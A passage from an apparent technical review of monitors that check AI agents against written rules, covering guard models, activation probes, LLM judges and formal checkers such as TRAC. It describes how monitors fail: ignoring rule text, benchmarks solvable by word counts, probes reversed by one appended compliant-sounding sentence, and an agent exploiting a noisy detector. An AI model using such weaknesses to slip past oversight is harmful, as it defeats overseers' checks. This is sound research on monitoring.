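| Add more irrelevant policies | 2.7% | 0% |

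When the guard had the violated policy, it cited the right policy number 91 to 95% of the time. The topic alone was enough to identify that policy, because the irrelevant ones came from other domains. The guard seems to report a violation if it has a policy on the right topic. That would explain why 169 of the 182 verdicts stayed "unsafe" under the permissive counterpart, which has the same topic.

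Li and colleagues had already found similar problems in other models. When they removed only the violated rules from the list, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the list also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that policy training had weakened the model's ability to reason about policies. That conclusion goes a little far, since the two models differ in size as well as training. But the result shows that training on pairs of rules and conversations doesn't guarantee that a monitor will use the rule.

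### The crossed benchmark

A detector can pass a simple swap test by reading only the rule if the permissive rule always makes the case compliant and the prohibitive rule always makes it a violation. An earlier set of 208 pairs by Sadhu and colleagues had this flaw, so they built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios.

One item concerns the checks that a bank runs on account holders. Rule A allows simplified checks on a dormant retail account below $1,000 and on a dormant institutional account below $5,000. Rule B exchanges the two limits. In both scenarios a bank applies simplified checks to a dormant account holding $2,500:

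| | Scenario 1: retail account | Scenario 2: institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: retail below $1,000, institutional below $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Rule B: retail below $5,000, institutional below $1,000 | compliant | violation |

A program computes the labels by comparing $2,500 with the limit that applies. To get all four right, a detector has to read the account type, find that type's limit in the rule and compare it with $2,500.

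A detector that reads only the rule gives both cases in a row the same score, although one is a violation and the other is not. Reading only the scenario fails in the same way for each column. Adding the two impressions together doesn't help either. Let the detector give *a* points for rule A, *b* for rule B, *c* for scenario 1 and *d* for scenario 2. It can compare each violation with each compliant case:

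- A1 beats A2 by *c* − *d*, and B2 beats B1 by *d* − *c*.
- A1 beats B1 by *a* − *b*, and B2 beats A2 by *b* − *a*.

In each line, one violation scores higher than the non-violation it is compared with exactly when the other violation scores lower. The detector therefore scores the violation higher in two of the four comparisons, whatever points it gives, and its AUROC within the item is 0.5. Only a detector that scores the combination of rule and case can do better.

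The benchmark has 200 such items from eight domains. A detector that guessed at random would get all four verdicts right on one item in 16, or 6.25%.

| Detector | AUROC | Items with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0–0.5% |
| LPG, with the rule as its policy | 0.535 | 1.0% |
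| Best probe refitted on crossed items | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering at once | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Several detectors did worse than guessing on whole items because they gave the same verdict to cases that differ only in the rule. The last row comes from one run with one prompt on a sample of 40 items. Its percentage matches 29 of 39, so one item probably had no usable verdict. The 95% confidence interval is 59% to 85%, far above every other row. The reasoning model also used much more computation, so the comparison shows that the items are solvable but not how much reasoning they require.

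The refitted probe scored 0.670, which suggests that a larger model's activations contain some information about how rule and scenario combine. But this experiment trained only small classifiers on top of a fixed model. Fine-tuning the whole model on crossed items might work much better. A developer with an oracle could generate as many of these items as needed by varying the limits in a rule and recomputing the labels.

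The training data for AdaGuard, a guard model from Feng and colleagues, includes traces that are repeated under a policy with a changed permission, threshold or exception. The four-billion-parameter version reached 89.3% accuracy on AdaGuard's own test set, compared with 59.0% for the model it started from and 67.3% for a DynaGuard model of the same size. On DynaBench, the benchmark that came with DynaGuard, AdaGuard scored 71.8% and DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. Each guard did best on its own developers' benchmark, and it isn't clear how far AdaGuard's training on changed policies carries over to rules from other sources.

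#### What a rule-blind monitor can still do

A monitor that ignores the rule's text can still be useful. It would probably flag an agent that insults a hesitant customer, because that looks bad under almost any rule. It fails when the verdict depends on a particular shop's policy. Suppose a shop pays refunds above £50 only as store credit. An agent that promptly sends £60 to a customer's bank account has broken the rule, but the conversation looks like good service. The monitor has no basis for flagging it. It will also keep flagging conduct even when an operator explicitly allows it.

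A held-out rule test can miss both this problem and the shortcut detector unless researchers also change the withheld rule and recompute the labels with its oracle.

The shop can run a limited audit even on the pressure rule, which has no oracle. It replaces "Do not pressure the customer" with "The agent may press the customer as hard as it likes". No conversation can break the new rule, so every violation the monitor reports is a mistake. Passing would prove less, because a monitor could simply have learned that "may" means compliant.

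### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

Sadhu and colleagues also checked whether public compliance benchmarks could reveal rule blindness in the first place. They trained bag-of-words classifiers that never compare a rule with a case:

| Benchmark | Best word-count AUROC | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | solvable by shortcut |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | solvable by shortcut |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | solvable by shortcut |
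| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | solvable by shortcut |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | clean |
| IFEval | 0.574 | clean |

The shortcuts differ between benchmarks. On SafePyramid, the classifier read only the rule, not the conversation. Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but its compliant and non-compliant documents differ in style, so accurate labels didn't remove the shortcut. On DynaBench, the classifier learned from part of the test set and predicted the labels of the rest. A classifier trained on the official training set instead did little better than guessing, so guards trained on that set have probably not learned this shortcut.

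IFEval's labels come from a formal oracle, a program that checks the finished text, and word counts predicted those labels poorly. When people or models write a case to illustrate a verdict they have already chosen, the wording tends to give the verdict away. A program that labels existing traces avoids this problem, although the traces may still contain accidental cues, such as a missing user message before each violation.

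The audit's strangest result came from running LPG on DynaBench. Its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy for an unrelated case, and 0.913 with no policy. This is partly because LPG reads a limited amount of text, so long policies push out the conversation. The result shows that adding the correct rule can make a monitor worse, but because of this truncation it isn't clean evidence of rule blindness.

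### Probes and thresholds in new domains

A detector of generic wrongdoing might still work on new rules if wrongdoing looked similar everywhere. To test this, Sadhu and colleagues pooled eleven datasets, fitted the probe on ten and tested it on the one left out. The mean AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a bag of words. When they withheld a whole family of datasets, probes fitted on the four compliance datasets averaged 0.552 on the seven safety datasets, which cover harmful prompts and answers. Probes fitted on the safety datasets averaged 0.476 on the compliance ones. The compliance scores ranged from 0.784 on OmniCompliance to 0.294 on a set of finance questions, where the probe mostly ranked violations below compliant cases.

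Within OmniCompliance, a probe's ranking of cases transferred well, with a mean AUROC of 0.952 on the domain it was fitted on and 0.943 on the others. The threshold transferred less reliably. At settings meant to catch 95% of violations, the false-positive rate averaged 27.7% on the original domain and 34.7% on the others, but it reached 77 to 94% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. A reused threshold will often work acceptably, but occasionally it will make the monitor flag most compliant cases. Without labels for the new rule, a team can't easily tell how many of the flags are wrong.

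Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found a more consistent failure on closely matched cases. He trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, then tested them on pairs with the same topic and similar wording, such as a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. After training on labelled matched pairs, the probes could again separate the two in all three models. For the shop, matched pairs would be conversations about the same product in which one agent reminds a customer of an offer and another badgers them.

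In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 points on unfamiliar data, which the study attributes to superficial patterns. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested whether the misleading parts of the activations could be identified and discarded. It ranked the parts by their usefulness on the training data and on the target data, but neither ranking found the set that transfers.

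Probes' verdicts are also easy to reverse. When Sadhu and colleagues added one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case, their probe reversed 72.4% of its correct violation verdicts, compared with 3.4% for a bag-of-words model.

### Prompting a reasoning model instead

These results raise the objection that training a monitor may be unnecessary. If a small model can apply an unfamiliar rule by reasoning step by step, a developer could instead give a strong reasoning model the rule and the trace.

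The crossed benchmark is good evidence for this view, since reasoning raised the same model's score from 0.507 to 0.849. Li and colleagues saw a smaller effect in the same direction. When they removed the violated rule, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 82% of cases with reasoning and 64% without. Prompting also did better than training on PolicyGuardBench, an unfamiliar benchmark, where a prompted GPT-4o had an F1 of 87.8% and the trained LPG had 77.9%. However, GPT-4o had an advantage because it drafted that benchmark's policies.

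The results are less convincing for models prompted to answer without much reasoning. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) later audited four general-purpose models with up to 70 billion parameters on OmniCompliance. The models were 90 to 92% accurate, but deleting the rule changed only 5 to 8% of their verdicts. Many of these cases can be judged without the rule, so the researchers separately examined those where deleting it had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In those cases, swapping in a rule from another domain changed at least 73% of verdicts. Some of the increase comes from selecting cases where the verdict was already sensitive to the rule. Still, the models evidently can use a rule when the scenario alone doesn't determine the verdict. Asking them to quote the relevant clause first didn't help, and it made one model significantly less accurate.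 The standard prompt also cut each rule off at 300 characters, so the deciding clause was sometimes missing.

An audit can also keep the rule and change the case. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B on 493 pairs of answers that should have received opposite verdicts. The model reversed its verdict in 37.7% of the pairs.

#### How well the strongest judges apply unfamiliar rules

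*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models by giving them a conversation and a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and asking for every rule the chatbot had broken. At the first level, the rules are independent. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites the policy using invented concepts that no model can have seen in training. The table shows how often two of the models named exactly the right set of rules. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, is an open model built to apply custom policies.

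| Level | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| Invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Exact match is a strict standard because a typical conversation breaks five to seven rules. The paper's error rates imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of individual rules at the first level and 6 to 9% at the third. A monitor that never reported a violation would misjudge about 34% at the first level and 21% at the third. So GPT-5.5 is clearly using the policy, but makes too many mistakes for a shop to rely on it alone. More reasoning helped most on the invented concepts and hardly at all on independent rules.

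Judging one rule at a time, with the related exceptions supplied, raised exact matches at the second level from 35.3% to 51.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 2.0% to 42.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out how rules interact, which a monitor that receives a single rule mostly avoids. The same change didn't help GPT-5.5 with invented concepts.

Some of the remaining errors look like milder forms of rule blindness. GPT-5.5 sometimes reported a violation when the chatbot had only mentioned or denied a forbidden claim. A monitor making the same error might flag "You don't have to decide today" as pressure. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rule that required output in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro approved an English answer because the user had written in English, applying a sensible general norm instead of the rule.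 In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges often listed the evidence against a verdict and then gave that verdict anyway, much as LPG cited a clause without applying it.

Better reasoning also can't supply a decision that the rule leaves out. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) studies rubrics that list several criteria without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. Even a frontier reasoning model prioritized one criterion without stating the trade-off. "Do not pressure the customer" similarly leaves open how much persuasion is acceptable when the customer would benefit from the product. A reasoning judge will give an answer, and the shop may not notice that the judge has made the policy decision for it.

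#### The cost of reasoning

Li and colleagues measured an average of 8.4 seconds per case for Qwen3-4B with reasoning and 0.24 seconds without. A million cases would take about 2,300 hours on one processor with reasoning and 66 hours without, and the time would grow with the number of rules if the monitor judged each separately. Deciding first which rules apply can limit this. The guard in *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) moves down a tree of policies to the relevant ones, then classifies the action under those. The published timing is for a separate part of the system, a permission gate, which averaged 1.33 seconds per task reviewed, compared with 4.80 for a fine-tuned language-model judge.

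LPG instead trains a fast model to imitate a slower one that reasons in words. The fast model averaged 0.75 seconds per case and was more accurate than the reasoning Qwen3-4B on two policy benchmarks (84.5% to 71.1%), both of which resembled its training data. But it kept 169 of its 182 verdicts when the policy changed to permit the conduct. Sadhu and colleagues audited only the fast model, so it isn't known whether the slower one could apply the changed policy and the fast one failed to learn to do so.

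## Comparisons of monitors that keep part of the rule formal

A monitor can't ignore a changed rule if a program applies the rule. Compiled policy gates work this way, but only when a program can read every fact in the rule from the log. A compromise is to have a learned model supply the facts that no program can read, such as whether the agent greeted the customer warmly, and then combine the facts using logic. The model then has much less to learn than if it had to judge a whole conversation. Alamdari and colleagues built such a system, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance).

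### How TRAC updates a rule

Suppose the shop's agent must greet each customer warmly before it discusses an order. With the propositions *greet* and *discuss*, the rule is

(not *discuss*) until *greet*

Plain "until" is the right operator here, because an agent that never greets the customer also breaks the rule. After each step, a language model (the *labeller*) decides which propositions are true. A program then rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the conversation must satisfy. For "until", it replaces

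*p* until *q*

with

[*q* now] or ([*p* now] and (*p* until *q*))

If the customer speaks first, *greet* and *discuss* are both false. The new formula is "false or (true and the old formula)", which simplifies to the old formula, so there is no verdict yet. If the agent then greets the customer, the left half becomes true and the agent has satisfied the rule. If the agent discusses the order instead, the result is "false or (false and the old formula)", which is false, and TRAC reports a violation.

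Other formulas change as the conversation goes on. "At some point the agent greets the customer, and later it gives its identification number" becomes "at some point the agent gives its identification number" after the greeting. TRAC can show the agent what remains as a reminder. Alamdari and colleagues tried showing reminders, choosing among several sampled actions, and switching to a more cautious model. In every pairing of agent and environment, at least one of these reduced violations.

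A shop can add or change a rule without retraining if the labeller already handles the rule's propositions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a similar system called TemporalGuard. The survey also notes that this kind of logic has no arithmetic over a moving window, so a rule such as "at most one offer per ten messages on average" would need a richer language.

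### TRAC compared with judges of whole traces

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language-model judges that read a whole log and a list of rules in English. The logs came from agents in three simulated environments. In one, agents delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". The others were a cooking game with four rules and a science task with five. They tested six models, from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, both as judges and as TRAC's labeller.

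TRAC had the highest F1 scores, and with a small labeller it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Some judges also received the true propositions at every step, but this didn't reliably improve their scores. Much of their difficulty was therefore in following the order of events rather than recognising them.

The comparison favours TRAC in some ways. The correct answers came from TRAC's own procedure with perfect labels, so a judge that noticed a violation but placed it at the wrong step lost marks. The prompt asked judges for one line per action, although step-by-step reasoning had greatly improved a small model on the crossed benchmark. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and a current reasoning model might do much better, especially if it could write and run its own checking program.

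#### Distance, number of rules and clutter

Alamdari and colleagues generated traces to find out where judges go wrong. Each step mentions a random animal, shape, colour and number. No event makes another more likely, so a model can't guess the answer from prior knowledge. The simple rule required event A and, at some later step, event B. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible paths, each an ordered series of events. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

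| What the researchers increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models began to decline at about 10 steps and fell to near chance; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined too, and smaller ones fell to chance |
| Rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most clearly in smaller models | The strongest models declined too |
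| Objects described in each step | Smaller models declined; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined too |

More precise English didn't reliably help, and neither did adding the formula to the prompt.

Two of the tests changed more than one thing at a time. Traces with a longer gap between events were also longer overall. In the test with several complex rules, the gap was about 23 steps for one rule, 117 for five and 40 for twenty, so the gap could account for part of the decline. Still, the results suggest that a judge could miss a second sales offer if the customer had turned down the first one many messages earlier.

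The researchers didn't run TRAC on these traces, because it makes no mistakes there if the labels are correct.

### How labelling errors combine

Real labels contain mistakes. In the cooking game, Qwen 2.5 7B labelled propositions with 87% accuracy and the other five models with 98 or 99%. All six models reached 98 or 99% in the science task, but only 77% to 79% in the truck environment. The largest models did no better than the smallest in the truck environment, so the errors there probably had a systematic cause that a stronger labeller would not fix.

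If a rule needs five propositions, and a labeller gets each one right 95% of the time with independent errors, the chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

This figure depends on the five errors being independent. All five labels would be right 95% of the time if the errors always occurred together, and 75% of the time if they never did.

A wrong label doesn't always produce a wrong verdict, which may be why TRAC did well in the truck environment. But a formula can also make a rare error much more damaging. Under the refund rule, one confirmation permits every later refund. Suppose the labeller wrongly reports a confirmation at 1% of steps, and the agent issues an unconfirmed refund at step 30. TRAC misses the violation if the labeller made that mistake at any of the 30 steps, which has a probability of

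1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

Long conversations are therefore a problem for TRAC as well as for judges. TRAC always keeps the order right, but the labeller can make a mistake at each extra step, and the formula then carries that mistake forward.

Asking the labeller several times may not help. If its errors were independent, a majority vote of five answers would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.1%. But *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) shows that repeated queries of one model produce correlated errors. A labeller that mistakes "fine, I suppose" for a confirmation will probably do so all five times.

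*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives the example of an agent that digs for gold in a grid, guided by an unreliable detector. A method that treated every reading as new evidence let the agent exploit the detector's errors by digging in the same square repeatedly. Accepting only readings above a threshold worked until an error exceeded the threshold. The most robust method took into account that a square's contents don't change between digs.

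A model can also distort a formal check when it translates the material to be checked. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates written reasoning into a small formal language. Programs check the calculations and the links between steps, and a language model audits only what the programs can't check. One model first extracts the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the reasoning, because a translator that saw it might leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. A shop could take the same precaution by fixing its formula and the definitions of its propositions before any model reads the conversation.

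### Chimera training

A learned model can also combine the propositions. This is useful when estimates of the propositions are too uncertain to treat as true or false. However, the model then needs examples of violations, and logs may contain none. In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) create the missing examples by combining parts of different compliant examples, a method they call *chimera training*.

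In logs that comply with the rule "if the agent issues a refund, the user has confirmed", no conversation has a refund without a confirmation. Chimera training would take a model's internal features for *refund* from a conversation with a refund and combine them with its features for *confirm* from a conversation without a confirmation. The logic of "if … then" gives this combination an exact label, a violation, so the network would learn that it breaks the rule even though the logs contain no example of it.

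Ascárate and colleagues tested this on pictures and videos, with rules about objects, collisions and relations between people. Their method trains a small network for each "and", "or" or "if" in the rule. These are the mean AUROCs for detecting violations:

| Data | Rules | Multiply the estimated probabilities | Train on ordinary compliant examples | Chimera training, one network per rule | Chimera training, one network per part |
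|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (videos of colliding objects) | 26 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages (photographs) | 16 | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.899 |
| VidOR (videos of people and objects) | 35 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.708 | 0.724 |

A network trained only on compliant examples labeled everything compliant. Chimera training, which uses artificial violations, improved on this whether or not the network was split into parts, so those violations account for nearly all of the gain.

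The first method in the table assumes that the propositions are independent. It reached 0.9995 on still pictures of simple objects, where that is roughly true, but did much worse on collisions, because one collision affects several propositions at once. The propositions in a sales conversation are probably dependent in the same way, since a customer who has declined an offer is more likely to receive another.

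Someone supplies each rule in advance, and the researchers explicitly exclude generalization to logical expressions that the system hasn't trained on. They reuse a trained part only when the same expression occurs again with the same underlying features. Training also needs correct labels for every proposition. The networks combine propositions without temporal operators, so "the confirmation came before the refund" would have to be its own proposition. For the refund rule, it would be simpler for a shop to stage some violations and have its oracle label them.

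### Learning a formula from labelled traces

Another approach is to make an uncheckable rule checkable. The shop's owner may know which conversations are acceptable without being able to write the rule as a formula. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, recover the formula from such judgments.

Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It picks two of them, builds a trace on which they disagree, and asks the person to label it. For example, the refund formula from the start of the report allows any number of refunds after one confirmation, but another candidate might require a new confirmation each time. The two formulas disagree on the trace "confirm, refund, refund". If the owner rejects that trace, the program discards the first formula and every other candidate that accepts it.

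Roy and Huang tested this on 36 target formulas. When the program compared its current candidate with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It needed 16.2 labels on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 in simulated environments that limit what can happen. This is far fewer labels than a monitor needs, and the resulting formula applies exactly to traces of any length.

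In these runs, a program that never made a mistake stood in for the person. The method permanently discards any formula that contradicts a label, so one wrong label removes the right formula. If a person labelled each trace correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of labelling 16 traces correctly would be 44%. When the method used an incorrect hint to narrow its search, it found the right formula in only 54 to 74% of runs.

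Random spot checks didn't reliably expose wrong formulas either. A version that compared only three rival formulas at a time needed slightly fewer labels but ended with a wrong formula in 135 runs in the simulated environments. Testing those wrong formulas on 60 random traces exposed only three of them. Most of the others differed from the target only on rare traces, which are often the ones a monitor is needed for.

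The propositions must also be given and correctly labelled. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) relaxes the second requirement by learning a formal description of a task from traces in which the propositions contain errors. Neither method adds propositions that nobody has supplied, so if the shop has no proposition for exploiting a customer's anxiety, more labelling will not put one into the formula.

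### Learned programs that must pass a test

A language model can also write a checker as ordinary code. In *SBCO*, Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that plan trips and fill shopping carts. The model wrote a checker for each constraint and revised it after comparing its verdicts with the benchmark grader's. The system kept a checker only if its precision was at least 0.80 and its recall at least 0.55, and otherwise left the constraint unchecked.

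| Constraint | Precision | Recall | Passed both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan stays within budget | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| The hotel is the highest rated | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Transfer times are reasonable | 1.00 | 0.17 | no |
| The restaurant is the closest to the attraction | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| The cart contains no unneeded product (hardest shopping level) | 0.14 | 0.71 | no |

The restaurant checker failed because no field in the data gave the distance. For transfer times, Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the feedback never showed how much time counted as reasonable. These match two of the reasons an oracle can't check a rule: the log lacks the evidence, or the rule's words have no stated measure.

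The thresholds are a sensible way to decide when to abstain, though a checker that only just meets them would still miss 45% of violations. The experiment began with constraints the benchmark could already grade. It shows that a model can rediscover many existing checks, but Kulkarni and colleagues leave open whether the approach works where constraints aren't explicit and checkable.

In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) use labelled answers to search for one to six short Python functions that together predict the labels. They built the functions using answers from GPT-4.1 and applied them unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When GPT-5.4 wrote the functions, F1 barely changed on programming problems (79.6% to 78.7%) but fell from 85.1% to 49.7% on function calls. Part of the fall may be overfitting, because the 85.1% was measured on the answers used to select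 the functions.

Results also depended heavily on which model wrote the code. On IFBench, where exact checkers already exist, functions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 of 81.5%, while those written by GPT-5.4 reached 42.6%. A learned checker always gives the same verdict on the same trace, but that verdict can be wrong, so the checker needs testing on fresh traces before it supplies labels.

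### Rules that logic cannot break down

Part of the pressure rule could be made formal. "No further offer after the customer declines" needs two fairly clear propositions, and an inventory log could show whether only two places are really left. Formalizing "the agent exploits a customer's weakness" doesn't help, because the formula is just "always not *exploit*" and the labeller still has to make the whole judgment.

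Defining such a proposition in code may change its meaning. Elkoussy and Perez compared a formal check of whether an agent's answer was grounded in its trace with a language model judge's verdict on whether the trace supported every claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but the formal check accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, rates that would produce about 75% agreement by chance. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the judge treated passing the formal check as necessary but not sufficient. Their figures don't fit this, because only about four in ten of the answers that the judge accepted can also have passed the formal check. The two evidently measured different things, though the experiment doesn't show which verdict was closer to a person's.

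Sometimes there is no agreed way to break a rule into parts. For example, the two studies of sales conversations used conflicting definitions of pressure. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that writing a formula means choosing whose interests to prioritise, and that a formal version may leave out much of a social concept.

Splitting a judgment into parts can also make it less accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judging an answer claim by claim with judging it as a whole. On the ASQA questions, all four judges were 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate when they judged the whole answer. On another dataset, every judge did at least as well claim by claim. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that judging small pieces can hide what is missing from the whole. A labeller that reads each message separately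 might likewise miss pressure that builds gradually.

The transfer problem therefore remains for whatever the logic can't handle. A shop could train a labeller on propositions with exact labels, such as whether the customer pressed *decline*, and hope that it also recognises when an agent exploits a weakness. This is a smaller task than judging the whole rule, because the labeller doesn't have to track the order of events. But the labeller would still have to apply what it learned to a proposition with a different meaning, and that kind of change gave the most erratic results when researchers withheld whole kinds of misconduct. TRAC's labellers scored 98% and 99% on concrete events such as taking a knife or opening a door, which is weak evidence that a labeller could recognise exploitation.
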